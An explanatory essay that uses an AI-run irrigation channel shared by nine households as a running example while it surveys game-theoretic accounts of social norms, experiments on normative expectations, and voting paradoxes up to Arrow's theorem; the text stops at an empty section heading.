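# Can the values behind group decisions be formalised so that AI systems coordinate with human social norms?

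## What would be formalised, and what it would be for

Social norms are informal rules that people in a group prefer to follow when they believe others follow them and expect them to do the same. Groups also rely on shared values, such as equality or safety, and on ways of settling disagreement, such as voting. In the 1960s Thomas Schelling and David Lewis began to describe norms and conventions using game theory, and computer scientists have since tried to write them into software. The work has become more practical as AI systems take on tasks that require coordinating with people, such as driving through a crossing or sharing out a scarce resource.

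Consider nine households that share an irrigation channel. An AI system operates the gates, and in a dry summer the channel carries too little water for everyone. The households could share it by equal turns (E), with the same number of hours for each. They could go by crop need (N), so that the thirstiest crops get water first. Or they could go by seniority (S), so that the household with the oldest claim takes its full share before the next one gets any. They disagree about which is best:

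| Number of households | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | E | N | S |
| 2 | N | S | E |
| 3 | S | E | N |

No rule is the first choice of more than four households, so the controller cannot simply do what a majority likes best.

Disputes of this kind are common in New Mexico. State law gives priority to the oldest claims, so in a shortage a senior user can leave junior users with little or no water. Many communities instead rotate the water or cut shares by proportion so that every user keeps some, as the Utton Center's *Shortage Sharing Project* at the University of New Mexico has documented. According to *NM Tradition of Repartimiento in Times of Water Shortage* (2016), a post by NMAA, the state's association of community ditches, some ditches have their rules in bylaws or court decrees, while on others people learn them from practice and from one another.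 Anyone who wanted to program the gates would first have to find out what those rules are.

The AI controller is realistic too. In *Mímir*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one in which a language model proposes each day's watering and a fixed simulation of the soil checks the proposal before it takes effect. In a retrospective test on field data from Michigan, Texas and Colorado, it used about 51% less water than the historical schedules. Its objective is purely physical, so it works out how much water a field should get without considering whose field goes short.

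That question comes up on the shared channel, and physical constraints do not settle it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes physical constraints, which an agent cannot break, from norms, which it can break at the risk of a sanction. The controller cannot send more water than the channel holds, but it can leave a gate open for an hour after a household's turn has ended.

### Habits, conventions, norms, values and preferences

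An engineer who watched the channel for a month could log who opened which gate, when, and for how long. The log would show many regularities, but not what kind each one is. To find that out, the engineer would have to ask what might change a household's behaviour or opinion.

| Term | On the channel | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | A farmer opens her gate at dawn because she always has | Would she carry on whatever the others did or thought? |
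| Convention | A red flag on a gate means that it is in use | Is it enough for her to believe that the others use red? |
| Social norm | Close your gate when your turn ends, even at night | Would she stop if she no longer believed that others do this and think she ought to? |
| Moral norm | Never foul the water that others drink | Would she feel bound even if everyone else fouled it? |
| Value | Equality between households | Can a rule serve it more or less well? |
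| Preference | Ranking equal turns above crop need | Which would she pick if she had to choose? |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses morning toothbrushing as its standard example of a collective habit, which nearly everyone follows but not because others do. It also describes the reverse case, a norm with almost no visible behaviour to go with it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. Hiding to avoid sharing makes sense only if they still felt bound by a norm of reciprocity, yet a count of shared meals would not have detected that norm.

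The tests for conventions, social norms and moral norms come from Bicchieri (2014). *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* gives the full definition of a social norm, which depends on two kinds of expectation. One way to apply the tests is to look at which excuses people accept. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "all my fellow soldiers did it" is no excuse for killing prisoners. Bicchieri grants that it is debatable whether social and moral norms can be sharply separated, and the same rule can be a social norm for one person and a moral norm for another. One household may keep to its turn to take water because its neighbours do and would object if it did not, while the household next door does so as a matter of conscience. Their gate records are identical until they hear that several families are taking water at night, and then the first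 household probably starts doing the same.

Values, unlike norms, can also be met to varying degrees. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) models norms as conditions to fulfil and values as objectives to pursue. A household either closed its gate on time or did not, but an arrangement can be more or less equal. People can therefore judge a norm by how well it serves a value. For example, equal turns may not serve equality well if one family has three times as much land to water as another, or three times as many people to feed.

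A preference carries the least information, because people can rank options the same way for different reasons. The three households that put seniority first may hold the oldest claims and want the water, or they may believe that a family's long-standing claim deserves respect.

### What a formal model is, and three uses for one

A formal model is a description exact enough that anyone who works through it by the same steps gets the same result. One kind is a game, which lists the people involved, what each can do, and how much each likes every outcome. Another is a function, which turns inputs into an output by a fixed procedure, for instance nine rankings into one rule for the channel. A third is a set of rules that spells out what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, and a program can check each opening of a gate against it. A fourth is a trained network, in which an algorithm adjusts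 a large number of internal weights until the outputs match a set of examples, such as years of gate records, without anyone writing the rule down.

People want such models for different purposes, and success at one of them is weak evidence of success at the others.

The most modest purpose is to predict what people will do. Bicchieri holds that any good model, however abstract, should make testable predictions. For example, if a model attributes conformity to fear of punishment, behaviour should change predictably when punishment is clearly absent.

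A more demanding purpose is to let a machine coordinate with people, which here means acting so that the parties meet one another's expectations and their actions fit together. Good predictions do not guarantee this. The controller might correctly predict that the family at the far end of the channel never complains, and give that family less than its share every week. It might also coordinate quite well with hardly any model of people, by posting a timetable, sticking to it and leaving the households to adapt.

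The third purpose is to show that what people do is justified, which a record of their behaviour can't settle. Suppose the controller goes by seniority, and all nine households expect this and plan accordingly, including the newest family, which gets nothing in August. The households predicted the outcome accurately and coordinated smoothly, but someone still has to give reasons why that family should or shouldn't lose its crop. A model can help by making explicit what a rule assumes and who loses out under it.

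### Games, equilibria, utility and reward models

Take two neighbours on the channel in a dry week. Each can keep to its turn or take extra water at night. Each likes best to take while the other keeps, and likes least to keep while the other takes. Both would rather that both keep than that both take. Writing 3 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst, with the first household's number first, gives this table of payoffs:

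| | Neighbour keeps to its turn | Neighbour takes extra |
|---|---|---|
| **Household keeps to its turn** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Household takes extra** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. If both households keep to their turns, either can move from 2 to 3 by taking extra, so that is not an equilibrium. If both take extra, a household that goes back to its turn drops from 1 to 0. Both taking extra is therefore the only equilibrium in this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, although both households would prefer that neither did.

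Bicchieri's argument is that a norm changes the game. Once the neighbours believe that people on this channel keep to their turns, think they ought to, and may punish those who do not, taking water from a neighbour who keeps to the rule is no longer attractive. The payoffs become:

| | Neighbour keeps to its turn | Neighbour takes extra |
|---|---|---|
| **Household keeps to its turn** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
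| **Household takes extra** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

There are now two equilibria, one in which everybody follows the norm and one in which nobody does. Which of them the neighbours end up in depends on what they expect of each other. (The numbers only rank the outcomes within each table. A 3 in one does not stand for the same amount of water as a 3 in the other.)

A convention needs no such change. If a red or a blue flag would mark a gate in use equally well, "all red" and "all blue" are both equilibria from the start. Neighbours bother to punish a household that takes water at night because it harms them, but not one that flies the wrong colour, because that household mostly harms itself.

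The numbers in such tables are utilities. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person likes better. For a household that ranks E over N over S, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 work as well as 100, 1 and 0, because the order is the same. The choice of numbers matters when a controller adds up the utilities of different households. In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) work with costs, where lower numbers are better, and show that a plain sum makes sense only if a unit of cost to one person is comparable with a unit of cost to another. An engineer who picks the sum because it is easy to compute has therefore made a decision about fairness, possibly without noticing.

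A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs by predicting how much people will like them. For the channel, engineers could show household members pairs of weekly schedules, ask which is better, and train a network to give the chosen one the higher score. The controller would then look for the schedule with the highest score. Unlike a utility function, which belongs to one person, a reward model usually comes from the answers of many people who may disagree, and the score does not show whose answers shaped it.

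### A claim in four steps

The strongest case for formalising norms is a chain:

1. When groups decide, they rely on shared norms and on some way of combining their members' judgements.
2. Researchers can represent those norms and combined judgements in a formal model.
3. A machine that acts on the representation will coordinate with the people concerned.
4. Coordination of that kind carries the moral content people care about, meaning whatever makes a norm right or wrong to follow, as distinct from the fact that people follow it.

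Each step can fail on its own. The household at the head of the channel may take what it likes because nobody downstream can stop it, and then the division of water reflects power and there is no shared norm to model. Where there is a norm, the representation may leave out something important. Bicchieri notes that the payoffs differ depending on whether a community is adopting or abandoning a norm, and that a payoff table cannot show the direction of time.

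Some of the most direct evidence on the two middle steps comes from traffic. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play 3,456 rounds of a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing and each tries to pass first without a collision. They tested five lightweight language models on moments from the recorded rounds. Giving a model the rules of a game is evidently not always enough to make it coordinate well. With only a description of the task, three of the five raised the risk of a collision without getting through first any more often, and a fourth avoided collisions by giving way too much.

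Yang and colleagues compared high-scoring rounds with low-scoring ones and derived three measurable principles: the outcome should become predictable early, one player should be ready to yield when the other pushes to go first, and the player with the advantage should keep priority. They wrote these into a language model's instructions and trained a small, fast program to reproduce the model's decisions. When people played against that program, the two players' combined score was 43% higher than when people played each other. In games between machines, programs trained only to imitate human players' movements did worse than this one. This is good evidence that an explicit representation can improve coordination, at least in encounters that last about six seconds, but weaker evidence that it represents a social norm. The principles are based on movements and scores, not on what players thought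 others ought to do, so by Bicchieri's test they may describe a convention rather than a norm.

The experiment does not reach the fourth step. Players gain points for passing first and lose them for collisions. One advantage that they respected was the vehicle's smaller penalty in a crash, 100 points against the pedestrian's 150, so the party with more to lose tended to give way. People may well behave this way at crossings, but a higher score cannot show that drivers should treat pedestrians this way.

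In Bicchieri's far worse example, families in communities with a norm of honour killing kill a daughter or sister because their neighbours expect it and would shun them otherwise. The norm is an equilibrium, and by Bicchieri's account everyone might be better off under another arrangement. A machine that learned to meet such a community's expectations would coordinate with it very well. Sileno and Zurek accordingly distinguish following a norm from endorsing it, and they treat checking whether norms still promote the values behind them as a separate task that must continue for as long as the norms are in force.

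## Social norms as expectations and conditional preferences

The idea that a social rule can be an equilibrium of a game owes most to the philosophers David Lewis and Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Lewis (1969) wrote about conventions, which arise where people mainly want to match what others do, and Ullmann-Margalit (1977) wrote about norms that arise where each person can gain by letting the others down.

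Lewis's kind of situation comes up on the channel every spring, when two neighbours have to clear silt from the same stretch. It takes two people, and one of them prefers dawn while the other prefers dusk:

| | Neighbour comes at dawn | Neighbour comes at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| **Household comes at dawn** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Household comes at dusk** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

This is a coordination game. Both "dawn" and "dusk" are equilibria, because each neighbour would rather work at the less convenient hour than turn up alone. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), quotes Lewis's definition of a convention in full. A regularity is a convention if almost everyone conforms to it, almost everyone expects the others to conform, and almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, provided that nearly everyone already does. People's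 preferences must also be roughly alike, and there must be another regularity that could have done the same job. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

The table does not show which hour the neighbours will settle on. Lewis explained the choice by precedent, and Thomas Schelling by the fact that some options stand out. Bicchieri replies that neither is enough unless people describe the situation in the same way and know that they do. A newcomer, human or machine, therefore has to learn the local hour from the channel's history.

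Ullmann-Margalit studied the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which the two neighbours are tempted to take extra water at night. On her account, such situations generate norms, backed by sanctions, that get people to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a general difficulty for explanations of this type: a norm's usefulness does not show how it came about, and many useless or harmful norms persist. Corruption, for example, can bring a society close to collapse without a norm emerging to end it.

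Keeping to one's turn is not an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so if people do comply, their preferences must have changed.

### Bicchieri's definition

Bicchieri considers situations that mix conflicting interests with a chance of joint gain. A rule for such a situation is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of the population meets two conditions:

1. *Contingency.* The person knows that the rule exists and applies to situations of this type.
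2. *Conditional preference.* The person prefers to follow the rule, provided that
   - (a) she believes that enough others follow it (*empirical expectations*), and either
   - (b) she believes that enough others expect her to follow it (*normative expectations*), or
   - (b′) she believes that enough others expect her to follow it, prefer that she does, and may reward or punish her (*normative expectations with sanctions*).

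The contingency condition ties a rule to a type of situation, and people can disagree about which situations belong to that type. In Bicchieri's example, a norm of revenge does not apply when the death was an accident. Similarly, the rule that a household closes its gate when its turn ends might not apply in a flood, when an open gate protects the fields downstream.

People usually form empirical expectations from what they see others do. Nobody can see the gates at night, though, so households may judge by the water level at dawn. If rain upstream keeps the level high, they can go on believing that everyone follows the rule long after several families have stopped. Bicchieri describes the same error with norms against premarital sex, where neighbours can see a pregnancy but not contraception use.

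The "ought" in a normative expectation expresses obligation. People also think that a driver ought to keep to the right, but they may only mean that doing so is prudent.

Bicchieri names three motives for complying with a norm: fear of punishment, a wish to please, and acceptance that others' expectations are reasonable. The first two lose their force when nobody will find out, so a rule about gates at night survives only if enough households have the third. Kelly and Davis (2017) argue in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology* that this list leaves too much out, because people who have fully acquired a norm want to follow it for its own sake and want to punish those who break it. On their view, Bicchieri's account accurately describes some norms but does not apply to enough of them.

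Under this definition, a norm can exist without being followed. A norm exists if enough people have the conditional preference, and they follow it only if they also think the conditions hold. Suppose all nine households would keep to their turns if the others did, but after one bad summer each believes the rest steal. The norm still exists, even though an engineer would find only theft in the gate records. A convention, by contrast, exists only while people follow it. In practice, a norm that people have stopped following may come back once they see others comply, whereas a group without a norm would have to build one.

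### How sure a household needs to be

In Bicchieri's main example of a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if neither does, and 4 and 0 if only one does. On the channel they could be tonnes of crop. Unlike numbers that only rank outcomes, these have sizes that matter:

| | Neighbour keeps to its turn | Neighbour takes extra |
|---|---|---|
| **Household keeps to its turn** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
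| **Household takes extra** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If a household takes extra while its neighbour complies, the neighbour loses 3 tonnes. Suppose this bothers the household in proportion to its sensitivity to the norm, k, so that it loses 3k in utility. Taking extra from a complying neighbour is then worth 4 − 3k. If the neighbour takes extra too, there is no penalty, because the norm applies only when the neighbour complies.

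Let p be the chance that the neighbour complies. The two choices are worth, on average:

- keeping to one's turn: 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p
- taking extra: (4 − 3k)p + 1 × (1 − p) = 3p − 3kp + 1

Keeping to one's turn is at least as good as taking when 3kp ≥ 1, or p ≥ 1/(3k). A household with k = 1 complies if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its neighbour will. With k = 0.5, the chance must be at least two in three. If k is below 1/3, the household takes even when it is certain that its neighbour will comply.

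Thresholds like these can make a norm fragile. For example, four of the nine households might have k = 1, three k = 0.5 and two k = 0.4, which gives thresholds of 1/3, 2/3 and 5/6. Each household judges p by the share of the other eight that comply. Everyone complies until a family with k = 0.5 sells to a newcomer who ignores the rule. The remaining households still see seven of eight complying, which is enough for all of them. When a second family with k = 0.5 sells to another such newcomer, they see only six of eight, and the two households with k = 0.4 stop complying. The last household with k = 0.5 then sees four of eight, so it stops too. The four with k = 1 see three of eight, which is just enough for them to continue. The two sales have led three other families to break the rule, although those families care as much about the norm as before.

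Bicchieri's own utility function is more general. Bicchieri (2005), in *A taste for fairness*, writes it in a form equivalent to

Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ × max { πₘ(s₋ⱼ, Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ)) − πₘ(s), 0 }

Here s is what everyone does, πᵢ is player i's material payoff, s₋ⱼ is what everyone but player j does, and Nⱼ is what the norm requires j to do given s₋ⱼ. The expression in braces is what player m has lost because j broke the norm. The maximum is taken over every player j to whom the norm applies and every player m other than j.

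The simplified version leaves out several things. In the full function the victim of a violation also loses utility, so a household that complies while its neighbour takes gets 0 − 3k instead of 0. That raises the threshold to p ≥ 1/2 + 1/(6k), which is two in three for k = 1 and five in six for k = 0.5. However much a household cares about the norm, it will not comply if it thinks its neighbour is more likely than not to cheat. (Bicchieri's worked example, with 2 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation and k = 2, puts the threshold at one half, but the arithmetic gives 5/7.)

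The full function also lowers bystanders' utility when one neighbour cheats another. It counts only the largest single loss, so taking an hour of water from each of eight families counts for no more than taking an hour from one.

The victim's loss helps distinguish norm followers from benevolent people. Suppose a household must choose between cheating its neighbour and being cheated. Bicchieri expects a benevolent person to accept being cheated if the loss is not too large, while someone who merely follows the norm may prefer to cheat. The full function always ranks cheating higher, because 4 − 3k is greater than −3k. The simplified function wrongly ranks being cheated higher once k exceeds 4/3.

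Neither version has a term for normative expectations. The chance p is an empirical expectation, and others' views of what one ought to do enter only through N and k, which the modeller fixes in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a general model that includes both kinds of expectation has yet to be developed. The sensitivity k is easier to determine. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) devised a paid task that measures it for each person, and related the results to how people play four well-known games.

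### Defining norms by attitudes

In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define norms in terms of normative attitudes, without mentioning preferences. A normative attitude might be a belief that people ought to do something, or a readiness to resent those who don't. On their account, a principle is a norm in a group if and only if a significant proportion of members have normative attitudes that match it, and a significant proportion know that this is so. On this view, the main function of norms is to make people accountable to one another.

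Brennan and colleagues' favourite example of a social norm is the custom among Oxford dons of passing the port to the left, which the dons justify at least partly by saying it is the done thing. A moral norm is one that people justify without appealing to what is done. Brennan and colleagues therefore ask what reason a household would give for complying, whereas Bicchieri asks whether it would stop if the others did.

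Gaus's (2014) review of *Explaining Norms* describes the counterexamples to rival definitions that Brennan and colleagues use to defend their own. In one, an imaginary people all condemn urinating in public pools and know that the others condemn it too. They all do it anyway, each believing that the others do not. Brennan and colleagues conclude that a norm can exist without anyone following it, so a definition that requires actual compliance must be wrong.

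Bicchieri's definition requires only a belief that others comply, which these swimmers have. They seem to lack the conditional preference, since they break the rule despite having the expectations that ought to make them follow it. Bicchieri could say that they comply only under threat of sanctions, and that this threat is missing under water because nobody can see what they do there.

A second counterexample, against Bicchieri, is a case in which everyone follows a rule while secretly wishing not to. This case is less troubling if a preference means a ranking of actions given one's expectations, because a household can badly want extra water and still prefer, on balance, to leave its gate shut.

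Gaus doubts that cases like these settle much, because they test whether a definition matches how English speakers use the word "norm", and a good explanatory model need not match that usage. In Gaus's view, Bicchieri's model is valuable because it makes surprising predictions that experiments have borne out, even if it mislabels a few odd cases. That seems right for anyone who wants to predict what the households will do. The definition by attitudes is more useful for finding out whether they would hold one another to account.

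### Why not just a taste for equality?

Economists have a simpler explanation of why people don't grab all they can: they care about what others get. In the best-known model, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), people dislike inequality. With two people, it works like this:

utility = own payoff − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead)

The weight α stands for something like envy and β for something like guilt. On the channel, a household that takes from a complying neighbour ends up 4 ahead, so its utility is 4 − 4β. If β is more than 1/4, the household does worse than the 3 it would get by complying. Fehr and Schmidt's model can therefore also explain why a household leaves its gate shut, and we can't tell from gate records alone which explanation is right.

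The same problem arises in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. According to Bicchieri's survey of the experiments, the most common offers are between 40% and 50%, and people reject offers below 20% about half the time. Bicchieri shows that if the norm is an equal split and k = 2β, the two models give the proposer the same utility.

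A conditional preference for following norms and a fixed dislike of inequality predict different behaviour in the ultimatum game when the setting changes but the money does not. If the experimenter calls the players "seller" and "buyer", proposers offer less and responders accept the lower offers. Many proposers keep more if they earned their role by doing well in a quiz, and responders accept lower offers if they believe a random device generated them. Bicchieri and Zhang (2012) point out in *An embarrassment of riches* that people share less when an experiment looks like a market. A fixed dislike of inequality predicts none of these changes because, as Capraro (2022) notes, such social preferences depend only on outcomes.

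In the norm model, the setting changes what the norm prescribes, while each person's sensitivity to the norm, k, stays the same. A responder accepts any offer above kN/(1 + k), where N is the amount the norm prescribes. With k = 1 and $10 to share, she accepts anything over $2.50 if the norm is $5. If a market setting lowers the norm to $3, she accepts anything over $1.50.

A variant with chips suggests that many proposers care about looking fair. Each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, and only the proposer knew this. Proposers offered close to half the chips, and responders rarely refused. The offer looked like an equal split but left proposers with about three-quarters of the value.

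In Matthew Rabin's model (1993), people care about intentions as well as outcomes, rewarding kind intentions and punishing unkind ones. But the model allows many different equilibria, depending on what the players believe, and places no limits on those beliefs. Bicchieri argues that norms limit these beliefs, since people judge an offer as kind or mean by what they had reason to expect.

The drawback of the norm model's flexibility is that someone has to specify N. In *Fairness and Social Norms*, Daniel Hausman praises the theory of norms in Bicchieri's book but argues that it cannot account for the ultimatum results without a theory of fairness as well. The objection has force, because the model explains very little if a researcher learns that the norm is $3 only by watching people offer $3. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov try to fill this gap in a separate paper on injunctive norms, which are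 norms about what one ought to do. They assume that people follow norms and derive what the norms prescribe from how good or bad each possible outcome is.

Until something fills that gap, the utility function works equally well whether N stands for equal turns or for seniority, and a household with a high k would follow either norm just as closely.

Hausman also criticises how Bicchieri builds the influence of norms into preferences. One concern is that a utility number mixes what a household wants with what it feels bound to do. A household that badly wants the water but holds back out of duty can get the same number as one that hardly wants it.

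### Experiments that ask about expectations

If Bicchieri is right, changing people's expectations should change their behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. To test this, experimenters have to ask people separately what they expect others to do and what they think others believe they should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several such studies and notes that there are still few.

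Xiao and Bicchieri (2010) used a trust game in which an investor could keep a fixed sum or pass it to a trustee, who could then send some money back. In one version, both players started with the same amount. In the other, the investor started with twice as much, so the trustee could make their amounts equal by returning nothing. Two reasonable norms, returning a favour and evening out what people have, therefore agreed in the first version but conflicted in the second.

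Most trustees sent money back when that reduced inequality, but most did not when it would have increased inequality. Investors correctly expected to get less back in the second case, but there, what people expected to happen no longer matched what they thought others believed should happen. When it was unclear which norm applied, people backed the one that favoured them. The households on the channel could do the same, with the oldest families appealing to seniority and the owners of the driest fields appealing to need.

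Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) gave proposers in an ultimatum game three options: $5 each, $8 for themselves and $2 for the responder, or a coin toss between those two splits. Most participants thought that others would regard both the equal split and the coin toss as fair. Proposers chose the coin toss most often when responders knew about the option and could see that the proposer had used it. When responders could not tell a coin toss from a deliberate choice, the $8/$2 split became the most common choice, even though many of the proposers who chose it knew what fairness required.

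In a study by Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), people dividing money with a passive partner learned what earlier participants had done, what those participants thought one ought to do, or both. Each kind of information affected their choices on its own, and so did both together when they agreed. But when one pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the information about what people had done affected their choices. This supports the requirement of an empirical expectation. If the controller posted a notice that most households disapprove of taking water at night, next to a log showing that most of them do it, the notice would probably not change their behaviour.

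Krupka and Weber (2013) found a way to measure normative expectations without relying on honest answers. They described the possible actions in a money-sharing game and asked people how socially appropriate each one was. Participants earned money for giving the most common answer, so the rating task was a coordination game. The ratings helped predict what other people did in different versions of the sharing game.

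The payment rewards participants for guessing what the others will answer, regardless of their own views. The method therefore detects normative expectations well, but it cannot detect whether anyone privately agrees with them.

### When everyone follows a rule that nobody likes

Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where people privately hold the same view but each believes that the others think differently. In the early 1970s, Robyn Dawes reported that landlords interviewed in Oregon all said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Bicchieri uses the idea to explain how norms that most people dislike can survive.

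Suppose the nine households never open their gates on Sundays. Each family privately thinks the custom is pointless but believes the other eight take it seriously, and the closed gates seem to confirm that belief every Sunday.

The custom of not irrigating on Sundays is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because nobody would mind if another family broke it, and the families' real attitudes are not common knowledge. Ullmann-Margalit's account does little to explain it, because the custom does not solve a prisoner's dilemma. Brennan and colleagues' account implies that there is no norm, because hardly anyone has the matching attitude and people therefore cannot know that it is shared.

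There may well be a norm by Bicchieri's definition, and the families may be following it. Each household expects the others to comply and believes that they expect the same of it. The belief about what the others think is false, but the definition requires only that people hold it. A household can also have a conditional preference for keeping the rule without liking the rule itself. This is the better answer for predicting what will happen next Sunday.

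It also shows how easily an AI system could mistake what the households want. A controller that learned from gate records would infer that they prefer no irrigation on Sundays, while one that surveyed their private opinions would infer that it could irrigate without offending anyone. On the first Sunday it did so, each family would assume that the other eight were outraged. To avoid both errors, the system would have to ask every household whether it minds Sunday irrigation and whether it thinks the others do. Publishing the answers might be enough to end the custom.

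## Group preferences and group judgements

A survey of expectations can show the controller which norms the households already follow. It helps less where they have not settled on one, as with the three ways of sharing water in a dry summer. When the members disagree, it is not clear that the group prefers anything, so advice to do what the group prefers may not help.

Four of the nine households rank equal turns (E) first, then crop need (N), then seniority (S). Two rank them N, S, E, and three rank them S, E, N. If they vote on the rules two at a time, the results are:

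| Contest | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| E against N | 7 to 2 | E |
| N against S | 6 to 3 | N |
| S against E | 5 to 4 | S |

The majority preferences form a cycle, although each household's ranking is consistent. Whichever rule the controller applies, most households would prefer a particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785.

A knockout vote does not help, because whoever sets the order of voting chooses the outcome. The rule that skips the first round always wins. If the households start with E against N, E wins and then loses to S. If they start with N against S, E wins overall, and if they start with S against E, N wins overall.

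An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences or judgements into one for the group. One that avoids circles is named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. Each household gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. An option's Borda score is therefore the number of times that a household prefers it to another option. E scores 7 + 4 = 11, while N and S score 8 each. (Much the same score turns up in the training of AI systems on human feedback, often without anyone having chosen it.)

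A supporter of seniority could still object that five of the nine households prefer S to E. The Borda result also depends on opinions that seem irrelevant to the choice between S and E. Suppose the four households that put E first change their ranking from E, N, S to E, S, N. S rises to 12 points and beats E, although no household has changed its mind about S and E.

Households can exploit this by misreporting their rankings. With the original rankings, the five that prefer S to E could agree to write down S, N, E. Then S gets 10 points, N gets 9 and E gets 8. In response to this kind of complaint, Borda reportedly said that his scheme was meant for honest people.

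### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any aggregation rule could avoid all such trouble. He set out conditions that a good rule might have to meet, which in their modern form are:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never a circle.
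- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is nobody whose strict preferences the group shares every time, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If every person ranks two options the same way in two situations, the group must rank those two the same way in both, whatever people think of other options.

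Arrow proved that with more than two options and finitely many people, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs does not always give an ordering, and the Borda rule violates the independence condition. With only two options, majority voting meets all five conditions.

The irrigation vote illustrates most of the proof. Ignoring ties, a set of households is decisive if the group sides with them whenever they all prefer one option to another and everyone else prefers the reverse. All nine households together are decisive by weak Pareto.

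A set of people that gets its way on one pair of options must get its way on every pair. Suppose four households can get E ranked above N even when the other five disagree. Let the four rank the rules E, N, S and the five rank them N, S, E. The group puts E above N because the four get their way, and N above S because all nine agree. To avoid a circular ranking, it must also put E above S, which only the four want. By independence, that result can't depend on anyone's opinion of N, so the four always get their way on E against S. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

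Suppose six households are decisive, and split them into four and two, as in the irrigation vote. All six prefer N to S, so the group does too. Only the two prefer N to E, so unless those two are decisive, the group puts E above N. Only the four prefer E to S, so unless those four are decisive, the group puts S above E. If neither part is decisive, these three rankings form a circle. A rule that never produces circles must make one of the parts decisive. The same reasoning applies to that part, and so on until a single household is decisive. A further step shows that this household, which wins when everybody else opposes it, also wins when some of the others agree with it, so it is a dictator.

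With three people and no ties, one can check every case. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) shows that Arrow's other requirements leave only eight candidate rules. Three are dictatorships. The others are majority rule, a rule that sides with the minority, and three rules that go against one particular person unless everybody agrees. For each of these five, D'Antoni finds a set of individual rankings that makes the group's preferences cyclic.

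People have drawn different lessons from the theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), William Riker and others took it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. James Buchanan had objected much earlier that Arrow was treating a group as if it were a person, and that there is no reason to expect a group to have orderly preferences. Arrow answered that an ordering has a more practical purpose, which is to keep the outcome from depending on the path taken to it. The knockout vote shows why the households might care about that.

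Buchanan's point still seems right about the nine households. They can choose a rule, but if they use Borda scores to choose E, it is hard to maintain that the count revealed an existing group preference for E, since another reasonable procedure would have given a different result.

### Giving up a condition

Many critics would drop the independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it surprising how little anyone has said in its defence. Arrow's example was an election in which a candidate dies after people have voted, where the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But the voters' preferences stay the same there, whereas independence compares situations in which they differ. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare A Bayesian Perspective*, blames the condition on the influence of logical positivism and thinks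 economists were wrong to read the theorem as a disturbing paradox.

Crop need is relevant on the channel because it is one of the three rules under discussion. Four households ranked seniority below both crop need and equal turns, which may indicate how much they dislike seniority. The best argument for independence is that voting methods without it tend to reward tactical voting. This would matter more for a controller that asked for rankings every week than for a single vote, because families would get practice at voting tactically.

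Relaxing the requirement that group preferences form an ordering has not worked well. Allan Gibbard studied rules under which strict group preferences must be transitive but ties need not be. If such rules meet Arrow's other conditions, they always produce an oligarchy, a set of people whose shared strict preferences become the group's and who can each block a strict group preference that goes against their own. If all nine households belonged to the oligarchy, E, N and S would all tie, and the controller would learn nothing from the result.

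A more promising possibility is that people do not disagree in every conceivable way. Suppose the households also have to decide how much water to hold back for August. Four want 10%, two want 20% and three want 30%, and each household likes an amount less the further that amount is from its favourite. Such preferences are single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority preferences never form a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. Here that is 20%, which beats 10% by 5 to 4 and 30% by 6 to 3.

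The three sharing rules don't fit on a line in this way. With three options, the one in the middle can't be anybody's last choice, but each of E, N and S is somebody's last choice. If just the two households that put crop need first came to prefer equal turns to seniority, the rules would fit on a line from seniority through equal turns to crop need, and E would beat both others. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that discussion sometimes moves people towards such a pattern.

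### Information about gains and losses

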